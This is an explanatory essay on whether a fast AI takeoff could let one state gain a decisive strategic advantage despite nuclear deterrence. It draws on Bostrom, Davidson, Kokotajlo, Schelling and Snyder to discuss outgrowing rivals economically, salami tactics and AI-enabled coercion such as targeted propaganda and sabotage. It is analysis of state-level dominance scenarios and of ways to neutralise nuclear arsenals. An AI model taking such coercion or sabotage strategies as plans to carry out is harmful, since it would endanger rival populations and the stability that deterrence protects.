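# Fast AI takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and the limits of nuclear deterrence

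## Decisive strategic advantage, fast takeoff and what nuclear weapons protect

Nuclear weapons limit what states can force on one another. A government that could lose its largest cities within the hour has reason not to invade or overthrow a nuclear-armed rival, even one that is far poorer and worse equipped. Several writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether this limit would survive a sudden leap in AI by one state. Much of the discussion concerns whether advanced AI could defeat the weapons themselves by locating submarines, breaking into command networks or shooting down missiles. A further question is whether AI could let one state dominate the rest even if every nuclear arsenal stayed safe.

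### Decisive strategic advantage

Such dominance is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses his wording, under which an actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom was thinking mainly of a single project that builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, well before its competitors. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a weekly reading guide to the book, explains his related term "singleton", which means one global decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of coordination between states. A decisive strategic advantage would enable its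 holder to create a singleton, but Bostrom treats whether the holder would do so as a separate question.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale finds Bostrom vague on what a singleton is and proposes a test that is easier to apply. Under Pimpale's test, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while continuing its own development. The two definitions can give different answers when a rival has nuclear weapons. A state that could keep every rival permanently a generation behind, but could not invade one of them without losing cities of its own, would pass Pimpale's test. It would arguably fail Bostrom's, because it would not control that rival's government. Some of the dispute about AI and deterrence is about which of these outcomes should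 count as a decisive strategic advantage.

The same capability could be decisive for one holder and useless to another, depending on whether they are willing to use it. In Pimpale's example, a bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy could treat it as an option. A real case is the early Cold War, when for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

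Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the same episode in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025. Winter-Levy called the concept underspecified because the phrase is used for several different things. Technological superiority is not the same as political control. He noted that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and the Taliban, and lost both wars.

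### Intelligence explosion and fast takeoff

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds up because AI systems do the research that improves AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, and its successors better still. Bostrom expressed this process as a simple equation, which Grace reproduces in *Superintelligence 6*, the preceding instalment of her guide. The rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). If human researchers supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next. If effort grows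 in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises exponentially. It rises even faster if recalcitrance falls, but if recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the rise is linear again. Grace uses Google to show how weak this feedback is in ordinary technology. If Google made its search 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would make its next improvements only 1.0005 times as fast.

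A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI so quick that rivals can hardly respond. Writers define "fast" very differently. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, spoke of weeks or months. Pimpale calls a rise over hours to weeks fast and one over months to years slow. An eight-month rise would therefore be moderate to Bostrom, fast to Rodriguez and slow to Pimpale. A broad definition, from a few weeks to a year or two, is more useful for nuclear strategy, because what counts as fast depends on how quickly other states can adapt. Winter-Levy considered the relative speed of AI progress and adaptation critical, arguing that dangerous windows open when AI produces a military advantage before the threatened states can adjust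 their forces.

A fast takeoff would not necessarily give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that the world's AI systems could together outperform humanity without making anyone dominant, if different parties controlled different copies.

### How a secure second strike works

A secure second strike is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When two states both have this ability, a first strike by either would be suicidal, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. The number of warheads matters less than how many of them an attacker could be confident of destroying. States have several ways to keep that confidence low.

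Submarines are generally the hardest nuclear weapons to find, and Britain relies on them alone for its nuclear deterrent. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so an attacker has to listen for them. But sound distorts as it travels through water, and shipping adds noise. Builders also design propellers, hull coatings and machinery to keep submarines quiet. Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they have such trouble detecting each other. He also said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would have gained very little.

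Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places under bridges, in tunnels and beneath camouflage netting, often at night or under cloud. The United States has no such launchers today, which Winter-Levy attributed to the alarm that nuclear missiles on American roads would cause. Its land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that rely on hardening to survive a blast. These missiles, submarines and bombers make up the American triad. The country keeps all three so that a method that works against one leaves the others intact.

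Surviving weapons are no use unless someone can order their launch. The American system for warning, command and communication has more than 150 components, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts, and some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to withstand a direct hit. Some states have also prepared to retaliate after their government is destroyed. British submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. They open it if they judge that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected that the national command had been destroyed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that the American president's sole authority to launch is a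 possible point of failure. A government worried about AI-enabled assassination could pass the authority down the chain, they write, though this would increase the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

How much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement, and specialists differ on it. The prevailing academic view is that the relative size of two arsenals hardly matters unless the attacker can be almost certain of destroying all of the other side's weapons, because the United States would still be devastated if a tenth of Russia's weapons got through. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation. On that view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and a state that could destroy most of an enemy's arsenal could make more credible threats. A deterrent might therefore weaken gradually while part of it survived, which the academic view largely rules out.

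### What a nuclear threat can and cannot prevent

Deterrence uses threats to stop a state from acting, while compellence uses them to make it act or give something up. Strategists generally consider compellence harder. A government can yield to a deterrent threat by doing nothing, without ever admitting that the threat influenced it, whereas yielding to compellence means giving something up publicly, often with no assurance that another demand won't follow.

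This distinction matters for AI because a state that leads in AI and wants to run the world has to compel other governments to disarm, change their policies or accept its authority. A laggard, a state that has fallen behind in AI, only has to deter if it wants to be left alone. Nuclear weapons therefore favour the laggard as long as the leader needs other governments to comply. They help the laggard less if the leader can take what it wants without anyone's consent. Once the laggard has lost a disputed island or its export markets, it is too late to deter the loss. It would have to use its nuclear threat to compel a reversal, which is harder.

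Winter-Levy, following the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, said that bargaining between nuclear states depends more on nerve than on strength. The side that cares more about the outcome will accept a greater risk of escalation, which limits how hard even a much stronger rival can press. This limit protects a state's vital interests, meaning whatever it might use nuclear weapons to defend, above all its territory and the survival of its regime.

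Nuclear weapons offer much less protection outside those interests. Goldstein and Salib argue that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine because the invasion did not threaten America's existence and a nuclear threat over it would not have been credible. Proxy wars between nuclear powers generally stay conventional, and the side with the better conventional forces can expect to win. They conclude that an America that had lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own soil, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The same reasoning seems to apply to a country's share of world trade or its prospects in space, where it would be hard to specify which act a nuclear threat was meant to deter.

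Nobody knows exactly where the protection of nuclear weapons ends. The nuclear threshold is the point at which a state would answer an action with nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, describes it as very hard to predict. The decision to escalate depends on how a government reads the danger to its regime, on domestic politics and even on personal honour, so one ruler might tolerate serious harm while another retaliates over a small provocation. This uncertainty restrains the leading state, which has to keep some distance from a threshold it cannot locate. It protects a lagging state less when the loss is minor, because the government must decide whether that loss is worth a war that would destroy its own cities. Salami tactics, in which a state takes what it wants in slices too small to provoke a full response, depend on the lagging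 state deciding every time that the loss is not worth a war.

### Defeating the arsenal or making it matter less

One way to gain dominance is to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. Lalwani named three ways to do this: a splendid first strike, which destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use any; an attack on the networks that carry the launch order; and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. AI could help with the first by combining faint signals from many sensors, with the second by penetrating computer systems, and with the third by telling real warheads from decoys. She and Winter-Levy still consider the task extremely hard. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at nearly the same moment, without ever having tested the plan on the real targets, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as netting over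 roads, dummy launchers and recordings of submarine noise. Interceptors would have less than 30 minutes to stop possibly hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost less than the interceptors do. Even perfect missile defences would not stop torpedoes or smuggled bombs. They find cyberattacks on command networks the hardest part to assess, though retaliation might follow anyway because of arrangements like Perimeter. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues, by contrast, that a large AI lead could make it possible to disarm a nuclear rival.

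The other route leaves the laggard's arsenal intact but makes it matter less. The laggard can still destroy cities, but the leader gains so much outside the laggard's vital interests that this power is no longer of much use. In Forethought's version, called outgrowing, one country comes to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without acting aggressively towards anyone. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a version in which the leader builds up military and economic leverage and uses it, along with persuasion, to extract concessions one at a time.

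This second route, outgrowing, may not lead to a decisive strategic advantage at all. Pimpale argues that mutual assured destruction rests on three assumptions: that a country's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, that they still have weapons to do it with, and that the damage would matter to the attacker. He holds that any decisive strategic advantage must break at least one of these, since otherwise the threat of retaliation would deter its use. Outgrowing appears to break none. Its defenders could reply that it gets around the first, because the laggard's leaders could still retaliate but would never have an occasion that made them willing to. But a government watching its country slide into irrelevance might see the slide itself as such an occasion.

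In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of *Situational Awareness* (2024), expects the resulting military lead to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, chiefly because AI would defeat the weapons. Forethought argues, tentatively, that a leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence mostly gives a state time, which it could not use without AI of its own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a surviving second strike would still limit what a leader could impose, and Goldstein and Salib agree as far as the homeland is concerned. Dan Hendrycks, Eric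 Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Others expect AI to take over much human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Amadori and colleagues call this group of views the "replacement doctrine".

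## The case that one state could outgrow its rivals without attacking them

In an August 2025 essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that one country could peacefully come to produce nearly all of the world's output. He called the essay speculative and held its conclusions tentatively. The argument's mathematics is simple, and most of the dispute is about its economic assumptions.

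### Why a lead in output could widen

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today and both grow by 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

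Davidson thinks advanced AI could end this pattern by letting countries produce labour as well as goods. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot buy more people in the same way, and extra machines add less and less when there are too few workers to run them. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the mental work people do and, with robots, the physical work too. A country with AGI could spend its output on chips, power stations and robots, which would do the work of additional people and produce more output to spend on chips and robots. This loop alone could sustain fast growth at a steady rate. But some of the new labour would also do research, and better technology would make the rest more productive. The growth rate would then keep rising, which Davidson calls superexponential growth.

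Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Forethought's essay acknowledges. If they are right, a country with an early lead in output might keep it, but its larger economy would not help it pull further ahead.

To show what would happen if growth did accelerate, Davidson uses a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, t is the number of years elapsed, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate at any moment equals k times its output. An economy twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate, whereas under exponential growth the rate does not depend on size.

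Suppose the world consists of two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/600 per year for each unit of output. The larger bloc initially grows at 10 per cent a year and the smaller at just under 7 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share | Leader's share under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 60% |
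| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 60% |

This simplified formula gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so it must stop describing any real economy before then. But it shows how a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in output. The laggard in this example is always five years behind, reaching an output of 60 in year 5 and 120 in year 10. A five-year lead matters far more when economies double within months than when they take decades to double.

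Davidson makes the same point without assuming that output becomes infinite. In the notes to Forethought's essay, he imagines a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than the laggard's, a 60–40 split. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, this leader is 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the laggard's and over 99 per cent of their joint total. For the gap to get this large, growth has to stay that fast for about 14 years. A leader only two years ahead would never get beyond twice the laggard's output at that pace. To get further ahead, it would need much faster growth, and Davidson finds it plausible that labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

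The equation favours the larger economy, whether or not it has the better AI. Davidson's simplest version assumes that every country gets AGI at the same time. He treats a lead in AI as a separate factor, which might make a country's economy large enough for accelerating growth to give it an advantage.

### Trade and the need for over half of world output

The simple version also assumes that each country grows from its own output alone. Countries that trade share the benefits of one another's production, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading among themselves, their bloc would have the remaining three quarters and would outgrow it.

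Davidson concludes that a leader needs over half of world output to outgrow everyone else. With that much, it could refuse to trade and still pull away from the others. It could also use this as bargaining power, agreeing only to trades that preserved its lead. A country with a quarter of world output has no such power, because its share would shrink towards zero if negotiations failed. Davidson doubts that such a country could bargain its way to a majority, because the obvious fair deal would leave everyone's share unchanged, and a century of trade has not given the United States more than half of world output.

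A lead in AI might raise a country's share of world output above half. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share he says rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. It went from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The notes to Forethought's essay show how he applies this to the United States. An American share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, giving the United States just above 70 per cent of world output. The same calculation takes China from about 20 per cent to two thirds.

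This is weak support for so large a number. The British figure covers four centuries, and industrialisation took up only the later part. Britain also started from such a small share of the world's output that other countries still produced 92 per cent of it after Britain's rise. The British case shows that a technological leader can grow faster than others for a long time, but it is little evidence of whether a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output could do the same.

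A coalition would not need such a rise. Davidson counts roughly 25 per cent of world output for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, which add up to just over half. The margin is so thin that the coalition would fall below half without Japan.

Davidson's equation also treats output as a single number, but a real economy needs many different things, such as roads, solar panels and robots, and no country makes all of them. Advanced chips are the hardest case because companies in many countries carry out essential steps in making them, including ASML, a Dutch firm that builds the machines for printing the finest circuits. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more chips.

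Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be costly but doubts that it would change the outcome. In his example, output falls to a third of its former level in every country, so a leader that had over half of the total would still have over half. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, with the leader's output still rising but more slowly than it otherwise would. If the economy later doubled every year, or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss. It might even avoid the loss, since a credible threat to leave could secure a trade deal that preserved its lead.

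His reply to a sudden break depends on everyone suffering equally. If a leader with 72 per cent of world output fell to a third of that while the others lost nothing, it would produce 24 to their 28 and lose its majority. The actual damage would presumably fall between these two cases, depending on which side had the chip industry. Gradual separation reduces this danger but gives other countries more time to learn from the leader's products.

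### How quickly others could copy the leader

Countries behind the technological frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make for itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century largely because they could adopt existing technology. Davidson sees the same pattern in AI, and says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose as the model used more computation to answer. A company that sells access to an AI system also lets rivals train their own systems on its outputs. Spies and hackers are difficult to stop, and a government could hardly keep foreigners from getting a few robots or chips to take apart.

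Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others, the most convincing objection to his argument. He expects a lot of it by default because AGI would give the leader abundant mental labour, which is most valuable when combined with machines, raw materials and physical labour, and most of these are abroad. For example, an American AI system might direct workers in Germany as they used their existing machines to build robots. If several American AI companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. A single American company could charge far more, but the robots would still be made in Germany and would then help build the next generation there. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI.

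To prevent this, the American government would have to act against its own companies. A firm that sells advanced technology abroad makes itself and its customer richer, but it also helps other firms in the customer's country learn to make the technology themselves. Competing sellers do not charge for this benefit and have no reason to care about it, whereas a perfectly coordinated United States could, in principle, include it in its prices and still outgrow everyone. The government would therefore have to ban many profitable sales and accept a smaller economy in the short term for a larger share of the world's future output. It would also risk losing foreign customers to Chinese AI companies. Many Americans would object to excluding other democracies from trade so that their own country could dominate.

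Forethought's essay describes two situations in which a government might make the effort anyway. A small group might seize power in a coup and use obedient AI systems to run the state and much of the economy, and could then block any trade that spread technology. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson thinks the coalition is more likely, and that a bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead. He thinks such an effort would probably succeed, but he does not know how hard it would be or whether any country would try.

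Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research, replied in the comments on Forethought's essay that Davidson was making diffusion look too powerful. He repeated an argument from an older post about leaks and spies (Kokotajlo 2019), which he had based on historical analogies and presented as one argument among many at best. He applied it to a China whose technology advances at 100 times the normal speed. American engineers who bought a new Chinese product would still need about as long as ever to dissect it, work out how it was made and adapt their own factories, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to dwindle, because no human researchers would be left to know the secrets and no human spy could join a workforce of AI systems in a data centre. He thought it would be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than a whole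 industry of people, and that a country with more advanced AI would be harder to hack.

Kokotajlo concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and other countries did not attack or blockade it.

Davidson did not see why copying should speed up less than invention. In an economy that moved 100 times as fast, goods would reach foreign buyers sooner and firms would adopt new products more quickly. An AI system that could design a machine from scratch should also be able to do the easier job of copying a finished one. He agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of the spread of technology, because companies reveal more through what they publish and sell.

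It turned out that Davidson had assumed both sides would have AI of similar quality, while Kokotajlo had been thinking of superintelligence on one side and people on the other. Kokotajlo accepted that copying could speed up almost as much as invention if Germany, France and Brazil had superintelligent workforces, but he did not think they would have them in time.

In the situation Davidson considered typical, the United States reaches superintelligence first, China is six months behind, and European companies use AI from both. Kokotajlo replied that Chinese AI six months behind would be hopelessly uncompetitive in the middle of an intelligence explosion. In AI 2027, when AI has made research on AI methods 100 times as fast, a project six months behind still lacks systems as good as the best human researchers. Davidson then estimated that six months in such a scenario might correspond to a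 millionfold difference in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. That would be far more than any advantage the United States has had over China in the past 70 years. He agreed that if Germany relied on Chinese AI, it might well copy too slowly to catch up.

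He still saw two ways for other countries to recover. First, the rapid improvement in software would eventually end, and they would then obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If the industrial explosion, the rapid growth of physical production by robots, still had years to run, they could catch up. Second, American companies might sell their best AI to foreigners. A single company that developed all of America's new technology itself would have good reason to stop German customers from using its AI to copy that technology. But a company that only sold AI to other businesses would lose nothing if some of its German customers used it to copy its American customers' technology.

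This led Davidson to ask why the winner would be a country at all. He thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one AI company could outgrow the world by itself, provided that it could also build up physical capital extremely fast. But if a company needs others and has to share its gains with them, he sees no reason why they should all be American. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have much to offer. The gains would stay within one country only if its government severely restricted trade. Factories in Germany would also count towards German output whoever owned them, and the German government could tax them. Kokotajlo replied with an analogy that Davidson found chilling. Europeans had once built many factories, mines and railways in their colonies, often through fairly peaceful trade, and this had not made the colonies dominant.

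Kokotajlo thought it fairly obvious that the United States could outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead. He also argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do the same. In his first example, Israel had 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, but he withdrew it because the Americans would catch up too quickly. In his revised example, Israel has superintelligence and the United States is six months behind. At 100 times the normal pace, Israel would make 50 years' worth of progress in that time. It could sell software, drugs and films worldwide, spend the proceeds on raw materials, and be mass-producing advanced robots by the time American factories started making their first.

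Davidson accepted that this would work if the leader came to control over half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the end of the software explosion. He was less confident that industry could grow so fast. He also expected existing companies to slow the leader down. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent rival could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that going around ASML would still delay the leader by months, because the company keeps its secrets on machines without an internet connection and in its employees' heads, and its suppliers needed many years to make what its factories contain.

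Davidson ended up thinking that Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might use sabotage to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years. ASML then couldn't hold out for a second customer. Sabotage would help the leader, but it is a form of aggression, so this argument doesn't show that a state could outgrow its rivals without attacking them. Kokotajlo put the probability of his fastest scenario, in which superintelligent systems design and build nanotechnology within three months, between 5 and 50 per cent.

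### Copying against self-reinforcement in a formal model

Davidson and Kokotajlo were comparing how fast rivals can copy a leader with how fast a lead compounds. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models both processes. It tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. Without other influences, the quality gap changes at a rate of λ times its current size. If λ is negative, copying gradually closes the gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. If λ is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than others can catch up.

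A lead can grow in this model even when λ is negative. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves it, and better AI finds wider use. The gaps in quality and usage both widen if the combined strength of these two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps would close on their own. Hardware shortages can interrupt this loop by limiting how much AI the leader can run, but a richer leader can spend more on hardware, which creates another loop.

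Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. In about a fifth of them, incomes moved back towards equality. Between 39 and 62 per cent produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, and the share was highest when the leader's head start lasted two years and investment responded quickly. If two blocs had equal populations, a hundredfold gap would mean that the leader produced about 99 per cent of their joint output, which is roughly the dominance that Davidson describes.

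These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Sytsma drew λ evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so over 60 per cent of the simulations began with a quality gap that reinforced itself. He based the top of the range on estimates of software progress that Davidson had helped to produce, so the model is not an independent check on Davidson's expectations. Sytsma also presents the results as patterns, not forecasts. The most informative pattern is that 96 per cent of the simulations with a hundredfold gap had a positive λ. The range would produce roughly 1,500 simulations with a negative λ, in which copying was strong enough to close the quality gap by itself, and only 82 of them reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years. This supports Davidson's judgement that diffusion is the main obstacle.

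### The precedent for later breakaways

Davidson's last objection is that members of a winning coalition could be outgrown in turn. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy, any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group ever outgrew another.

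Forethought's essay lists several reasons why the risk of further splits might not deter a group from breaking away. Some would take the risk, as people who stage coups do, even though one coup makes another more likely. AI might let members make binding promises never to split the bloc again. Davidson puts more weight on two other reasons. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a coalition together, because no smaller group within it would have a comparable cause to unite around. And if the winner were a single country, its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

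A government's power over its own territory would not hold together the coalition that Davidson considers most likely. By his figures, the United States would produce almost exactly half of the coalition's output. Its allies would be helping it outgrow China and Russia, and it might soon be able to outgrow the allies too. They would have only a common ideology and American promises to rely on. One commenter doubted that even a single country would hold together, because governments can restrain their elites partly through the population's support, which might not help much if the population had become poor compared with the owners of AI.

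### Why there would be no attack to answer

Davidson deliberately left military questions out of Forethought's essay, including whether the leader could win dominance by force and whether other countries would use force to stop it. When Winter-Levy pointed out that nuclear weapons might prevent a richer state from dominating a poorer one, Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this.

His argument still matters for deterrence because a leader that outgrew its rivals would give them little to retaliate against. It would build factories on its own land, restrict some exports and decline some trades, as states do all the time. In the example with blocs of 60 and 40, the laggard's output almost triples in just under ten years, from 40 to 118, while its share of the total falls from 40 per cent to 2. Its people could grow richer throughout, and its government would have no invasion to repel and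 no obvious day to issue an ultimatum. Much of the change would also come very late, as the laggard still has a seventh of joint output after nine years and loses most of that share in the next eleven months.

To stop this with nuclear threats, a laggard would have to compel the leader to share its technology, reopen its markets or stop growing. The leader could reasonably doubt that any government would risk its own cities over another country's growth rate. A threat of sabotage or conventional attack might be more credible, but if the laggard carried it out, it would be the side that started the fighting.

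This advantage lasts only as long as the leader doesn't need to use force. Kokotajlo admitted that his imaginary Israel would eventually have to turn its economic lead into conquest or control of resources in space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up. Conquest would threaten the vital interests of nuclear-armed states and give them something to retaliate against.

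## The case that a leader could coerce or subvert a nuclear state in small steps

A leader that has grown far richer than its rivals may still want things they control, such as a disputed island, a military withdrawal or a change of policy. If it demanded everything at once, a nuclear-armed rival might conclude that its survival was at stake. So the leader might take one thing at a time, or wear the rival down until it could no longer refuse. This requires a smaller lead than outgrowing the rival does, but it works only if the leader can win each minor contest and the rival never considers one worth a nuclear war.

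### Why nuclear threats are least believable against small losses

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes threats that everyone believes without being told from threats that a government has to work to make believable. He puts the dividing line roughly at the national border. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. An adversary knows that a government threatening nuclear war over something abroad would be risking its own cities for something it could live without.

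Every commitment, even a firm one to defend a border, has a threshold below which it does not operate. Schelling writes that no country is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken foreign soldiers stray across the line. An adversary can exploit this by starting with a trivial violation and calling it a mistake if anyone objects. If nobody does, it can treat the first violation as a precedent and go a little further. Schelling compares these salami tactics to a child told to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then begins to wade, and his parents never see him clearly disobey.

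A state can answer a small trespass with a small conventional reprisal, but nuclear weapons are much harder to scale down. This matters most to a state with few other sources of power. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that Russia will end up in this position, since its economic influence would wither if it could not compete in AI, leaving it with only the "binary and unreliable influence" of its arsenal. Each time the AI leader encroached slightly, such a state would have to either accept a minor loss or threaten a nuclear strike.

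Schelling also warns that salami tactics do not always work. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba step by step, apparently without realising that American patience had limits. He thinks the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too minor for the United States to answer.

### The stability–instability paradox

Glenn Snyder described a related problem in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. He argued that the more stable the nuclear balance between two states is, the less stable the balance between them becomes at lower levels of violence. In a passage quoted in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson 2024), Snyder reasons that two states will feel freer to use a few nuclear weapons in a limited way if they know that neither can disarm the other. Later writers have mostly applied the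 idea to conventional fighting and call it the stability–instability paradox, a name Snyder did not use. Trager (2024) explains in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that "stability" refers to the likelihood of nuclear war and "instability" to the likelihood of conventional war. The idea is that states that acquire secure second strikes feel safer fighting conventional wars and so fight more of them.

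The laggard's best protection, an arsenal that can survive an attack, is also part of its problem. If everyone is confident that the arsenal will survive and that nobody wants a nuclear war, the leader can press harder in small disputes. The laggard is equally free to start such disputes, but the leader expects to win them.

During the Cold War, American strategists feared that the Soviet Union might invade Western Europe for this reason. Trager notes that many of them wanted to tie a conventional war there to a global nuclear one, which they called "coupling". A laggard could try something similar by stationing nuclear weapons near a disputed territory or letting local commanders decide when to fire them. Schelling thought American proposals to give local commanders that decision came partly from a wish to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to make it look that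 way. Such steps would make a nuclear reply to a small attack more believable but also make an accidental war more likely.

Johnson distinguishes two interpretations of the paradox, and the leader's risk depends on which is right. In the "red-line" model, fear of nuclear war reliably limits violence, so small conflicts carry almost no risk of becoming nuclear. In the "brinkmanship" model, small conflicts produce concessions precisely because they might get out of control, and both sides share that risk. Snyder's own essay gives some support to the brinkmanship model. He listed events that could upset the nuclear balance by making it seem more dangerous to wait than to strike first, including an exchange of threats and a conventional war that one side was losing.

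Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and argues that AI-enabled weapons would make escalation more likely, because faster and more complex fighting leaves people with less control. He illustrates this with two fictional crises over Taiwan, which he does not offer as predictions. There is little direct evidence either way, because no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and nuclear powers have never fought each other with AI-enabled forces. If he is right, a leader with faster weapons would be more likely to win a small conflict but less able to stop it from escalating.

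### Military superiority in a regional dispute

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls the strategy of extracting concessions one at a time "escalation management". The leader would try to influence how the other government judged each demand, so that none seemed to justify a nuclear reply.

In the essay's main example, the United States wants to secure Taiwan's independence from China. It could use its advantage in AI to build up overwhelming conventional forces gradually, with no single step dramatic enough to provoke a war. Meanwhile, sophisticated propaganda would encourage a consensus among the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan was unwinnable and would end in humiliation. China's leaders would then decide not to fight, even though they still had all their nuclear weapons.

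AI would speed up weapons research and make mass production cheaper, and it might help target propaganda better. A nuclear response would seem disproportionate because the United States would not have attacked anyone. China would have to threaten nuclear war over an arms build-up or, later, over a political declaration by Taiwan.

But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and a Chinese leader who lost it might not expect to stay in power. Losing Taiwan could therefore come much closer to threatening China's vital interests than a quarrel over fishing grounds or a remote reef would. The build-up would also give China time to prepare. The essay itself concludes that the United States could probably not undermine China's deterrent even if it won the race to advanced AI, because China could respond with its own AI industry.

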